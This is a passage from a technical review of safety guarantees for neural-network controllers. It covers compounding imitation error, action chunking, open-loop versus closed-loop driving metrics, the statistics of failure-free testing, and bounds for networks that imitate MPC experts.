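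A less demanding method is to add random noise to the expert's actions before they reach the plant, but record the actions the expert intended. The recordings then include recoveries from small errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They prove that when half the data come from undisturbed runs and half from noisy ones, the closed-loop error grows at most in proportion to T. This holds even for plants that are unstable on their own, provided that the plant and policies are smooth and the expert's own loop is stable.

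On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, one batch of noisy demonstrations worked about as well as repeated rounds of DAgger. Training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the result when the noise was large. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances may be undesirable on highly dexterous robots, and the same objection applies to any machine that could hurt someone.

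### Acting several steps at a time

Action chunking can prevent compounding error without changing the data. The network predicts a sequence of actions, and the machine carries out several of them before it reads the state again. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works if the plant is stable on its own, the chunks are long enough, and the plan is stable under the network's own assumed model of the plant. The closed-loop error then stays within a constant factor of the error on the data, however long the run. Control engineers traditionally advise against acting without new measurements, because the machine cannot correct itself in the meantime.

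In the plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), how often the network replans can determine whether a disturbance grows or shrinks. Suppose the network responds to a state x by planning eight actions, starting with 0.2x and each 30% smaller than the one before. If the machine carries out all eight, the plant's natural decay outweighs the actions and the state ends at 0.80x. If the network instead replans from the current state after every step, the machine applies 0.2 times that state each time, and the state reaches 2.14x after eight steps. The disturbance still grows if the machine carries out up to five actions before replanning, but shrinks if it carries out six or more.

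Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task for a robot arm, with networks trained on 100 expert runs. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate, but predicting long sequences and executing only the first action did not. The theorem suits this task because a low-level controller holds the arm at the position the network commands. Chunking was disastrous in HalfCheetah, where actions don't pass through such a controller.

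In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) doubt that compounding error is the main reason why chunking helps in practice. They point instead to the demonstrator's memory. A person who pauses before inserting a part remembers how long the pause has lasted. If the network receives only the last two camera frames, it has no record of that time, and the robot may hover over the part until time runs out. A longer chunk keeps the robot moving through its planned actions until the pause is over.

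They tested this on a simulated furniture-assembly task with three demonstrators: a human, a script that used only the current and previous states, and the same script with hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements added. Every network received two frames and predicted 15 actions, of which the robot carried out between 1 and 15 before looking again. After training on the plain script, the robot did best when it looked after every action. With the human or the altered script, an intermediate number of actions between looks worked best. Three other simulated tasks showed the same difference between human and scripted demonstrators.

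Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations from the plain script, the best chunk was four actions long, which suggests that compounding error did matter there. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the preference only slightly towards shorter chunks. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each with 40 human-triggered corrections, had a slight effect for the plain script and no noticeable effect for the altered one.

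A longer memory made more difference. With 1,000 demonstrations from the altered script, networks given 12 to 20 frames that carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of trials. The best two-frame network, which carried out six actions at a time, succeeded in 90.6%.

The two groups' results conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues used at most 100 expert runs on Tool Hang, the range in which Zeng and colleagues also saw signs of compounding error. Zeng and colleagues suggest another possible cause. The Tool Hang expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs could make the recorded behaviour depend on information unavailable to the network. Zeng and colleagues tested the effects of data size and corrections on only one simulated task, so their results don't establish how much compounding error matters elsewhere.

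The chunk length is a setting of the machine, and changing it alters neither the network nor its held-out error. Yet Zeng and colleagues report that choosing it well can raise the success rate by tens of percentage points. Long chunks also delay reactions. Some robots now act for half a second to a second between readings, and a car at 100 km/h would travel 14 to 28 metres in that time.

### Do errors against recorded driving predict closed-loop results?

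The usual open-loop driving test compares the path a network plans with the path a human took in the same recorded scene. Displacement error is the average distance between the two paths. In a closed-loop test, the network drives a simulated car.

Early comparisons, mentioned in the first section, suggested that displacement error is a poor measure of driving ability. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that the top open-loop entry in the 2023 nuPlan Challenge drove poorly in closed loop. On nuScenes, another collection of recorded drives, a small network achieved state-of-the-art open-loop results using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic. Most driving in nuScenes is straightforward, so carrying on as before is usually close to what the human driver did.

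Displacement error only partly matched driving performance when *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five driving networks in simulations built from real traffic. VAD had the lowest displacement error, at 0.89 metres, but UniAD had the highest success rate, at 47%. AD-MLP came last on both measures.

The 2026 correlation study collected published scores for networks tested in both open loop and closed loop. Its closed-loop measure is the driving score of Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. Most of its open-loop measures come from NAVSIM, which checks a four-second plan against recorded traffic for collisions, road boundaries and progress.

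| Open-loop measure | Networks | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement error (−1 would be perfect) | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM overall score | 8 | 0.90 |
| NAVSIM progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM staying on the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| NAVSIM time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| NAVSIM no at-fault collision | 8 | 0.45 |

The first figure does not match the study's data, which give a correlation of −0.14 across the seven pairs listed. With so few networks, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

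At-fault collisions, the NAVSIM measure most directly about safety, is the weakest predictor. One reason is that all eight networks score between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so it barely distinguishes them. Another is that the driving score rewards more than safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for driving too slowly. Under the stricter of two scoring protocols, a car that finishes its route after hitting a pedestrian scores 50, one point more than a car that finishes with two penalties for driving too slowly.

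SafeDrive, the network with the best collision score, ranked third of eight on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. The study attributes this to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because the study also reports that the protocol behind these eight scores counts slow driving separately.

Compounding error is only one possible explanation for the remaining gap. The other cars in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths whatever the network does, while those in Bench2Drive react to it. Turning a planned path into steering and braking also adds errors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* adds that open-loop scores often penalise a valid alternative, such as waiting where the human overtook. Comparisons within one family of networks are more reliable. According to the correlation study, Waymo researchers found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failure rates followed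 a power law within a single family as data and computing grew, but the relationship did not hold between families.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends reporting at least one test on recorded drives and one in which other traffic reacts to the car. Reactive tests are slower and noisier. Evaluating one network in the CARLA simulator takes hours, and the scores vary considerably from run to run.

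## How much can testing without a failure prove?

Closed-loop tests measure safety more directly than any comparison with an expert, because the number of runs that end in a collision or another failure reflects both compounding errors and bad decisions that the network copied. But a safety-critical controller should fail so rarely that most tests contain no failures, and seeing no failures does not mean that the probability of failure is zero.

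### The rule of three

Suppose that each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N runs all succeed is then (1 − p)^N. By the usual convention, testers rule out every value of p that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/N. A single failure in the N runs raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/N.

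The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true failure probability were above the limit, at least 95% of such tests would produce a failure. The figure does not mean there is a 95% chance that this controller's failure probability is below the limit.

Many published tests are small by this measure. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) checked a learned driver in a kart-racing game against rules such as a speed limit. It ran the driver 100 times and recorded the total and worst safety margins for each rule. Even if the driver had kept a rule in all 100 runs, its probability of breaking that rule could still have been 3%. The study also kept the track and goal fixed, so the runs differed only because of randomness in the driver's actions.

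### From one decision to an hour

Safety targets usually refer to an hour or a mission, while a controller may make many decisions a second. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, convert one to the other with

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

where p is the probability of failure per decision, K the number of decisions per hour and t the number of hours. At one decision a second and p = 10⁻⁶, the probability of failure is 0.36% an hour. A controller that gets 99.9999% of its decisions right would therefore fail about once every 280 hours. In the other direction, a limit of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, at ten decisions a second, requires p to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

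The formula treats decisions as independent and every wrong one as a system failure. In a closed loop, wrong decisions tend to cluster, like the 54 seconds of right turns in the ACAS Xu tail chase, and many do no harm. Both effects lower the hourly risk, so p × Kt is an upper limit as long as every failure involves at least one wrong decision. Counting failures per run or per hour, rather than wrong decisions, avoids both assumptions.

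### Three billion hours

The most often quoted limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one machine. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years.

The target is less strict than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That figure is for one critical system, and an aircraft has many.

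Butler and Finelli reached a similar result and then examined ways to shorten the test. One is to run it faster than real time. If checking one decision takes a tenth of a second, showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission takes 1.3 years of testing for a controller that decides once a day, and 1.14 million years for one that decides ten times a second. They added that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

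Testers can also estimate reliability by fixing each fault they find and projecting the falling failure rate forward. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six faults. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years because the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in data from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

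Redundancy does not reduce the testing needed, because its benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and proving independence at the required level takes as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. Suppose three separately written programs vote once a second, and each is wrong on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, the probability that two are wrong together is 3 × 10⁻¹² per vote, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly figure could be as high as 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the errors were independent. Networks trained on the same expert recordings share the same gaps in the data, which is an obvious reason to expect them to fail together.

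### The same sum for cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did the calculation for self-driving cars, using 2013 crash rates for human drivers in the United States.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
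| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals this | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than this, if the car is 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

At an average of 25 miles per hour, a fleet of 100 cars running day and night would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Testing requires the fewest miles when there are no deaths, but that is unrealistic for a car only as safe as a human driver, which would be expected to have three deaths in 275 million miles. The human rate used for comparison also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

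With a larger fleet of two thousand cars driving at the same pace, covering 275 million miles would take under eight months. But developers can't collect this data until the cars are on public roads, so the public bears the risk while the data is gathered. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as results come in. Even a large fleet may provide little evidence about a rare condition if most of its miles come from a few familiar cities.

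### Can earlier evidence fill the gap?

The rule of three ignores everything engineers knew about the controller before the test. Bayesian statistics lets them include it. Littlewood and Strigini represent prior belief about the failure rate by a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

[(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]^a

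An observer who starts with no preference among failure rates has a = 1 and b = 0, and the expression becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, this observer expects even odds of a thousand more. The observer also assigns 95% probability to a failure rate below 3/t₀, the same limit as before.

A stronger prior helps, but nearly all of the resulting confidence then comes from the prior. Suppose an engineer wants to be 50% confident that a system will survive a million hours, after testing it for only a thousand hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini give one prior that achieves this (a = 0.11, b = 837.2). An engineer with that prior was already 45.8% confident before the test, so the thousand hours added about four percentage points.

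Such confidence might come from a development method's good record, but if the method has succeeded in all of ten earlier projects, an observer with no initial opinion should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12, or 92%. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is hard to argue for a new network in a new role. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that costly analyses that declare accidents sufficiently improbable often turn out to be wrong.

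*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) is more optimistic, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and rejected the idea that they had set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴. What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

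### Simulating rare failures

Computing power now makes much longer tests feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini accept. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors would complete 3 billion hours of testing in 300 hours. The main doubt is then whether we can trust the test software and the check that decides if a run has failed.

Rare-event simulation also reduces the number of runs needed. In importance sampling, testers draw dangerous conditions more often than they occur and give each result a smaller weight to compensate. The network from the first section that copies its expert except between 0.90 and 0.91 fails in one run in 200 when starts are spread evenly from −1 to 1. If testers draw starts only from 0.8 to 1, one run in 20 fails. That interval holds a tenth of all starts, so each failure gets a weight of 0.1, and the estimate is again 0.5%.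 If they drew only from −1 to −0.8, they would find no failures and estimate zero. The estimate is correct on average only if testers sample every region where failures occur.

Splitting works in stages. Testers run many encounters until some bring the aircraft within, say, 10,000 feet, then restart many copies from those states to see how many get within 2,000 feet, and repeat with smaller distances. If one run in 1,000 reaches the next threshold at each of three stages, the overall probability of reaching the last one is 10⁻⁹, and the testers need only several thousand runs per stage. The plant needs random disturbances after each restart so that the copies diverge. Testers also need to know how failures develop to choose the stages, and they may miss a controller that fails suddenly from an apparently safe state.

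### A tube around the predicted path

Conformal prediction bounds how far the plant will stray from a predicted path. It suits developers who have a model of the closed loop but do not know how accurate that model is. For 99% coverage, they could proceed as follows:

1. Run the closed loop 999 times, with starting conditions drawn as in use, and predict each path with the model.
2. Score each run by the largest distance between the predicted and actual states at any step.
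3. Sort the scores and call the 990th smallest d.
4. Draw a tube of radius d around the predicted path of the next run.

The next run stays inside its tube at every step with at least 99% probability, because its score is equally likely to fall in any place in the ranking of all 1,000 runs, and in 990 of those places it is no larger than d. For n earlier runs and an allowed miss rate α, the rank to use for d is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A poor model makes the tube wider, but the guarantee still holds. At most 1% of runs can have a tube that avoids the unsafe set and still end up unsafe.

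The 99% is an average over starting conditions and over possible sets of 999 runs. If we apply the procedure to the network with the faulty band, using a model that predicts the state halves at every step, about five of the 999 runs would start in the band and have large errors. The procedure ignores the nine largest scores, so d would be zero and the tube would have no width. The guarantee would still be true because 99.5% of runs follow the prediction exactly, but every run that starts from 0.905 leaves the safe region.

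Conformal prediction doesn't avoid the need for large samples either. With α = 10⁻⁹, it needs about a billion runs to give a finite tube.

### What the guarantees assume

Tests can easily fail to be independent. An hour of driving at ten decisions a second contains 36,000 decisions, but consecutive ones involve almost the same state, so they amount to far fewer separate tests. Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition than independence, called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the runs would not change their joint probabilities.

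The test conditions must also have the same distribution as the conditions in use. For the ACAS Xu networks, a bound obtained from straight-flying intruders would not have applied to the turning intruders that Sheikhi and Bak tried. Importance sampling and splitting change how testers draw the runs, but the corrected estimate still refers to one assumed distribution.

A simulated test covers only what the simulator includes. Suppose a sensor fault that occurs once in a million hours always makes the controller fail, and the simulator doesn't include that fault. The true failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, even if the developers record billions of simulated hours without a failure. Road tests don't have this problem, but they are slower and more dangerous.

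Finally, the controller must stay the same. Retraining can change a network's output in any state, so the old version's failure-free hours don't count as evidence for the new one. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If developers test 20 unsafe versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. They need either a fresh test of the version they select or a stricter pass criterion that accounts for the number of attempts.

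### A 2026 proposal for statistical certification

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to require a statistical bound on an AI system's failure probability before it goes into use. The regulator would first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. A tester would then check the system without looking inside it. Their example is a network that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking, with δ = 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.

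The tester takes images that the network classifies correctly and adds random disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise. For each disturbed copy, the tester records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. The tester then fits a normal curve to the confidences from each original image's copies to estimate the probability of error for that image, averages these probabilities over all images, and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total is no more than δ.

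Hoeffding's inequality concerns the average of n independent values between 0 and 1. The chance that the true mean exceeds the sample mean by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to α gives a margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) at confidence 1 − α. For 10,000 successes at 99% confidence, the margin is about 0.015, or 0.016 in the two-sided version, which covers errors in both directions. The exact calculation behind the rule of three gives 0.00046. Hoeffding's margin is larger because it holds for any failure rate, including rates near one half, where samples vary most.

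The difference grows as the target falls. To bring the margin down to 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. An exact test with no failures would require 4.6 × 10⁹ trials, or 77 minutes at the same speed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative and say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance. They do not report that sample size or a measured result for the braking system.

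Larger samples would not fix the other problems. The tester starts from correctly classified images, so the estimate leaves out pedestrians the network misses in undisturbed images. The comparison is also between a probability per image and a limit per hour. At ten images a second, with every error counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Finally, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations out on a normal curve, and a sample of a few thousand has no data that far out to show whether the curve fits.

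Levy and Perl cite a study in which the method's estimates for small ACAS Xu networks came within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That supports using it to estimate fairly common errors, but not to certify a rate of one in a billion. The more useful part of the proposal is its procedure, in which a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable before the developer measures anything, and others can repeat the test after an update. For a braking system, the test should count collisions in closed loop, with a target rate that is low enough to be meaningful for safety but can still be checked by testing.

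### A low probability or no failures at all

A bound on the probability of failure does not rule out failures. In the network with the faulty band, making the band a thousand times smaller would reduce the failure probability to 5 in a million for evenly spread starts, but every start inside the band would still fail. This matters when a user's conditions differ from the average. An operator who flies slow drones near a base for fast jets might meet the ACAS Xu tail chase far more often than a model of general air traffic predicts. It matters even more if someone can deliberately choose the conditions.

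Software with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million hours. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish such a rate from the "probability of perfection", the probability that the software has no relevant faults. If that probability is 99%, the chance that a software fault ever causes a failure is at most 1%, however long the system runs. Proofs and careful design provide evidence that the software has no such faults, but this evidence is uncertain too, since a proof can contain a mistake or describe the wrong plant.

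For some hazards, the right target is the probability that the system will fail, because no proof of safety can cover every conceivable disturbance. Wind gusts have no agreed maximum, sensors break at random, and other drivers can do things that no controller could survive. Similarly, a city comparing self-driving cars with human drivers needs to know which will have fewer accidents, since both will have some.

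## When does a bound on imitation error guarantee safety?

A clean test record only limits the probability of failure, but a uniform bound on imitation error can rule out failure if the expert tolerates errors of that size. Suppose the expert keeps the plant safe even when disturbances change each of its actions by up to η. If the network's action differs from the expert's by at most η at every state the closed loop can reach, then the network behaves like the expert under a disturbance it tolerates, so the expert's safety guarantee also covers the network.

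In the one-number plant, the expert's closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t). An imitation error d changes this to

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d

If |x(t)| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5, then |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The next state is also in the safe region, where the bound on d still holds, so the state never leaves that region. Errors accumulate, but the loop halves the effect of each earlier error at every step, so their combined effect never exceeds η + η/2 + η/4 + … = 2η.

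A network can have an average error of only 0.001 over the safe region and still be unsafe. Suppose it copies the expert exactly except at states between 0.899 and 0.901, which make up 0.1% of the interval from −1 to 1, and its action there is too large by 1.0. From x = 0.9, the next state is 0.45 + 1.0 = 1.45, which is outside the safe region. A second network, whose action is too large by 0.4 at every state, has 400 times the average error but keeps the plant in the safe region, although the state settles at 0.8 instead of zero.

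The acceptable error depends on the expert. The expert u = −0.2x is also safe in this plant, because it holds the state where it is, but it leaves no margin for error. A constant error of 0.001 takes the state from 0.9 out of the safe region in 101 steps. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of controllers, that a network with a small, bounded error makes the closed loop only close to safe. Other disturbances reduce the acceptable imitation error. If gusts can push the state by 0.3 a step, the limit for the first expert falls to 0.2.

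### Planning with room for error

Most of the work on inherited guarantees uses a model predictive controller as the expert, as in the impact wrench example. This controller searches for the lowest-cost plan that keeps every predicted state and action within limits and ends in a terminal set. The terminal set is a region around the target where a simple known controller keeps the plant safe.

The terminal set ensures that once the planner has a valid plan, it will have one at every later step. After carrying out the first action, it can keep the rest of the old plan and add one action from the simple controller. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

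That argument assumes the plant ends up where the plan predicted. If an error pushes it elsewhere, the rest of the old plan may cross a limit. Robust model predictive control therefore plans within tighter limits than the real ones, and usually tightens them further for later steps. In the one-number plant with η = 0.1, the gap between the predicted and actual state can reach 0.1 after one step, 0.22 after two and 0.993 after six, because each step multiplies the existing gap by 1.2 and can add another 0.1. To allow for this, the planner has to keep its sixth predicted state within 0.007 of zero, and it cannot plan a seventh step. If it can rely on feedback that halves the existing gap at every step, the gap never exceeds 0.2, and the planner can plan any number of steps ahead.

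### Checking the tolerance one run at a time

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, combined a robust expert with a statistical test of the network. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the tolerance η.
2. Design a predictive controller with limits tight enough to absorb any input error up to η, relying on feedback to shrink the resulting gaps.
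3. Compute its action at many states and train a network on the results.
4. Draw random starting states and let the network control the simulated plant until it reaches the terminal set, where the simple controller can take over. At every state on the way, compute the expert's action as well. The run passes only if the two actions never differ by more than η.
5. Use Hoeffding's inequality to turn the share of passing runs into a lower limit on the true share. If the limit is too low, add more runs or retrain.

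Counting whole runs keeps the samples independent, and putting the network in control avoids the distribution shift of ordinary held-out data.

The example is a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. The action is a coolant flow between 0 and 2, and η is 0.0051, about 0.25% of that range. The planner looks 180 steps ahead, and by the published formula its state limits at the end of the plan are about 27% tighter than the real ones. The network was trained on 1.6 million samples. In validation, 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed. Subtracting the 0.87-percentage-point margin from Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that the reactor is stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting states.

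The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC. The network took 3 milliseconds per action, while the expert took 0.71 seconds on average, which is too slow for a reactor model that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds.

The guarantee is statistical because the test checks only a sample of runs. About 45 of those runs exceeded the tolerance η at some point, so this network does not satisfy the uniform bound. The theorem does not cover those runs, though they may still have been safe, since staying within η is sufficient for safety but not necessary. An exact calculation from the same counts would raise the certified share to about 99.8%, but more runs could not raise it to 100%. The percentage applies only to starting states drawn evenly from the region where the expert can find a plan.

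The expert's design also determines whether any network can meet the tolerance. Hertneck and colleagues note that an earlier robust design would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on this reactor, which is far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

### From samples to every state

To get a bound that holds everywhere, engineers need to know how much the actions can change between samples. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. In one dimension, L limits the steepness of the graph.

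Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, give a short proof. Let κ be the expert and π the network, with Lipschitz constants L_κ and L_π. Suppose the error at every sample is at most ε_D, and every state x lies within a distance δ of some sample xᵢ. Going from π(x) to κ(x) by way of the sample gives

|π(x) − κ(x)| ≤ |π(x) − π(xᵢ)| + |π(xᵢ) − κ(xᵢ)| + |κ(xᵢ) − κ(x)| ≤ ε_D + (L_π + L_κ)δ

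The error anywhere is at most the largest sampled error, ε_D, plus the combined steepness, L_π + L_κ, times the distance δ to the nearest sample. To keep this bound within a tolerance η, the samples must be close enough that δ ≤ (η − ε_D)/(L_π + L_κ).

In the one-number plant, the expert u = −0.7x has a steepness of 0.7. Suppose the network's steepness is at most 1.3 and its largest sampled error is 0.1. The tolerance is 0.5, so δ can be as large as (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.7 + 1.3) = 0.2. Five samples, at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, are enough to prove the network safe.

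The same five samples would miss the narrow band around 0.9. But a continuous network whose error climbs to 1.0 within a distance of 0.001 must have a steepness of about 1,000. The formula then requires a δ of about 0.0004, which means about 2,500 samples. A few of those would land in the band and reveal the error.

### Setting the bound before deployment

Alsmeier and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a design procedure. They first choose the tolerance and design a robust predictive controller for it. They then set limits on the network's steepness and its error at the samples, calculate how closely the samples must be spaced, compute the expert's action at each one, and train the network. If the trained network is within both limits, it needs no statistical validation. They applied the procedure to two simulated plants.

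| | Chemical reactor | Drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | Four concentrations | Altitude and vertical speed |
| Error the expert tolerates | 0.05 mol/L (10% of the input range) | 3 newtons (5% of the input range) |
| Error allowed at the samples | 0.01 | 2 |
| Steepness of expert + network | 3.15 + 3.5 | 20 + 25 |
| Greatest distance to a sample (δ) | 0.0060 | 0.0222 |
| Samples | 6,417,883 | 1,231,052 |

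The networks broke no limits in 100 simulated runs of each plant. The reactor network's largest sampled error was 0.0014, and the formula gives a certified error bound of about 0.041 everywhere. Nearly all of that bound comes from the term for the gaps between samples.

Generating 6.4 million samples takes about 37 hours of computing at the reactor expert's average of 20.73 milliseconds per solution. The resulting network is 35 times faster than the expert, though the extra speed is unnecessary for this reactor, which requires a new action only every 30 seconds. Robustness also reduces the range in which the drone can plan to fly. Its planner doesn't rely on feedback to shrink the gaps, so by the 29th step the tightened limits remove about 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range.

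The proof also has two weak points, the first of which is its estimate of the expert's steepness. For the reactor network, Alsmeier and colleagues calculate a true upper limit on steepness from the weights, and they scale the weights down during training whenever that limit exceeds 3.5. They have no such formula for the expert, so they measured its steepness at 10,000 states and used the largest value, 3.15. The expert may be steeper somewhere between those states. With the errors achieved at the samples, the bound would still hold if the expert were up to 45% steeper than measured, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the expert stays within that margin.

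The other weak point is the sampling requirement. A predictive controller varies smoothly within regions, and a different set of limits becomes active at the boundaries between them. The theorem requires each state to have a nearby sample in its own region, but Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense sampling alone doesn't ensure this. They leave the final choice of spacing to heuristics and tuning.

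A different method replaces the network with kernel interpolation, which builds a smooth function that passes exactly through the samples. *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues, 2023) bounds the interpolation error by the product of two factors, one that depends on where the samples lie and another that depends on a norm measuring how complicated the expert is. Its algorithm samples more densely where the expert is more complicated. On the reactor that Hertneck and colleagues used, the algorithm finished in 9 hours, though on a different computer, and produced a controller that takes less than 50 microseconds per action. A more realistic example, a cold plasma device, took 66 hours.

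But no finite set of samples can give an upper limit on the expert's norm. Tokmak and colleagues extrapolate the norm from two sampling densities and say this heuristic may sometimes fail. Both methods therefore depend on an assumption about how the expert behaves between samples, which samples alone can't confirm.

### Counting the samples

The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points along each axis, a plant with two state variables needs 10,000 samples, one with four needs 100 million, and one with six needs 10¹². Computing 10¹² solutions at 20.73 milliseconds each would take one processor more than 650 years. Halving the distance between samples in six dimensions requires 64 times as many. A controller that works from camera images has an input for every pixel, so covering its input space is infeasible.

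The samples can be spaced further apart if the network's output changes less steeply or its error at the samples is smaller. In a 2025 paper, Alsmeier and colleagues trained a network to match both the expert's action and its slope at each sample. On a simulated pendulum with 350 samples, this reduced the network's steepness and its largest error at the samples. Matching slopes improves the constants in the formula but does not remove the exponential growth.

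Linear plants are easier to analyze. With linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the predictive controller's action is a piecewise-affine function of the plant's state. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proves that a network of known size can represent such a controller exactly, though training may not find that network. *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (2022) computes a bound on the error for a linear plant with input constraints, and *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) tests whether a trained network is accurate enough to keep such a plant stable.

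### Experts that switch abruptly

The covering argument fails if the expert's action jumps. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and the expert steers 10 degrees left if the car is slightly left of centre and 10 degrees right if it is slightly right of centre. A continuous network outputs almost the same angle on both sides of the centre line, so its error on at least one side must be about 10 degrees or more. In general, if the expert's action jumps by J, no continuous network can have a uniform error bound below J/2, however large the network or its training set. Ordinary training also tends to average the two actions, which here would steer the car straight ahead, towards the obstacle.

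The 2026 theorem by Alsmeier and colleagues allows the expert to be irregular on a negligibly small set of states, such as a boundary line. This doesn't help with large jumps, because a continuous network can't stay within ε of the expert on both sides of a boundary where the expert's output jumps by more than 2ε.

In *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts*, Tang and Hauser (2018) studied the problem on several simulated machines. In one task, a motor swings a pendulum upright from a random start. The pendulum can finish at any of three angles, each a full turn from the next, and a small change in the start can change which angle is best. A network predicts the whole path, and a tracking controller follows it. Tang and Hauser compared a single network with a classifier that picks one of several smaller networks, each trained on one family of paths.

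| Model | Held-out error | Successes in 1,000 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.046 | 717 |
| Classifier and 10 networks, grouped automatically | 0.051 | 1,000 |
| Classifier and 3 networks, grouped by final angle | 0.030 | 998 |
| The same 3 networks after further training to reduce the error (three variants) | 0.026–0.028 | 896–969 |

The model with the highest error never failed, and training a nearly perfect model further to reduce its error made it less reliable. Near a switch between families, the single network predicts a final angle between two upright ones, and halfway between them the pendulum hangs straight down. The classifier sometimes picks the wrong family there, which produces a large error, but the pendulum still ends upright because both families are almost equally good.

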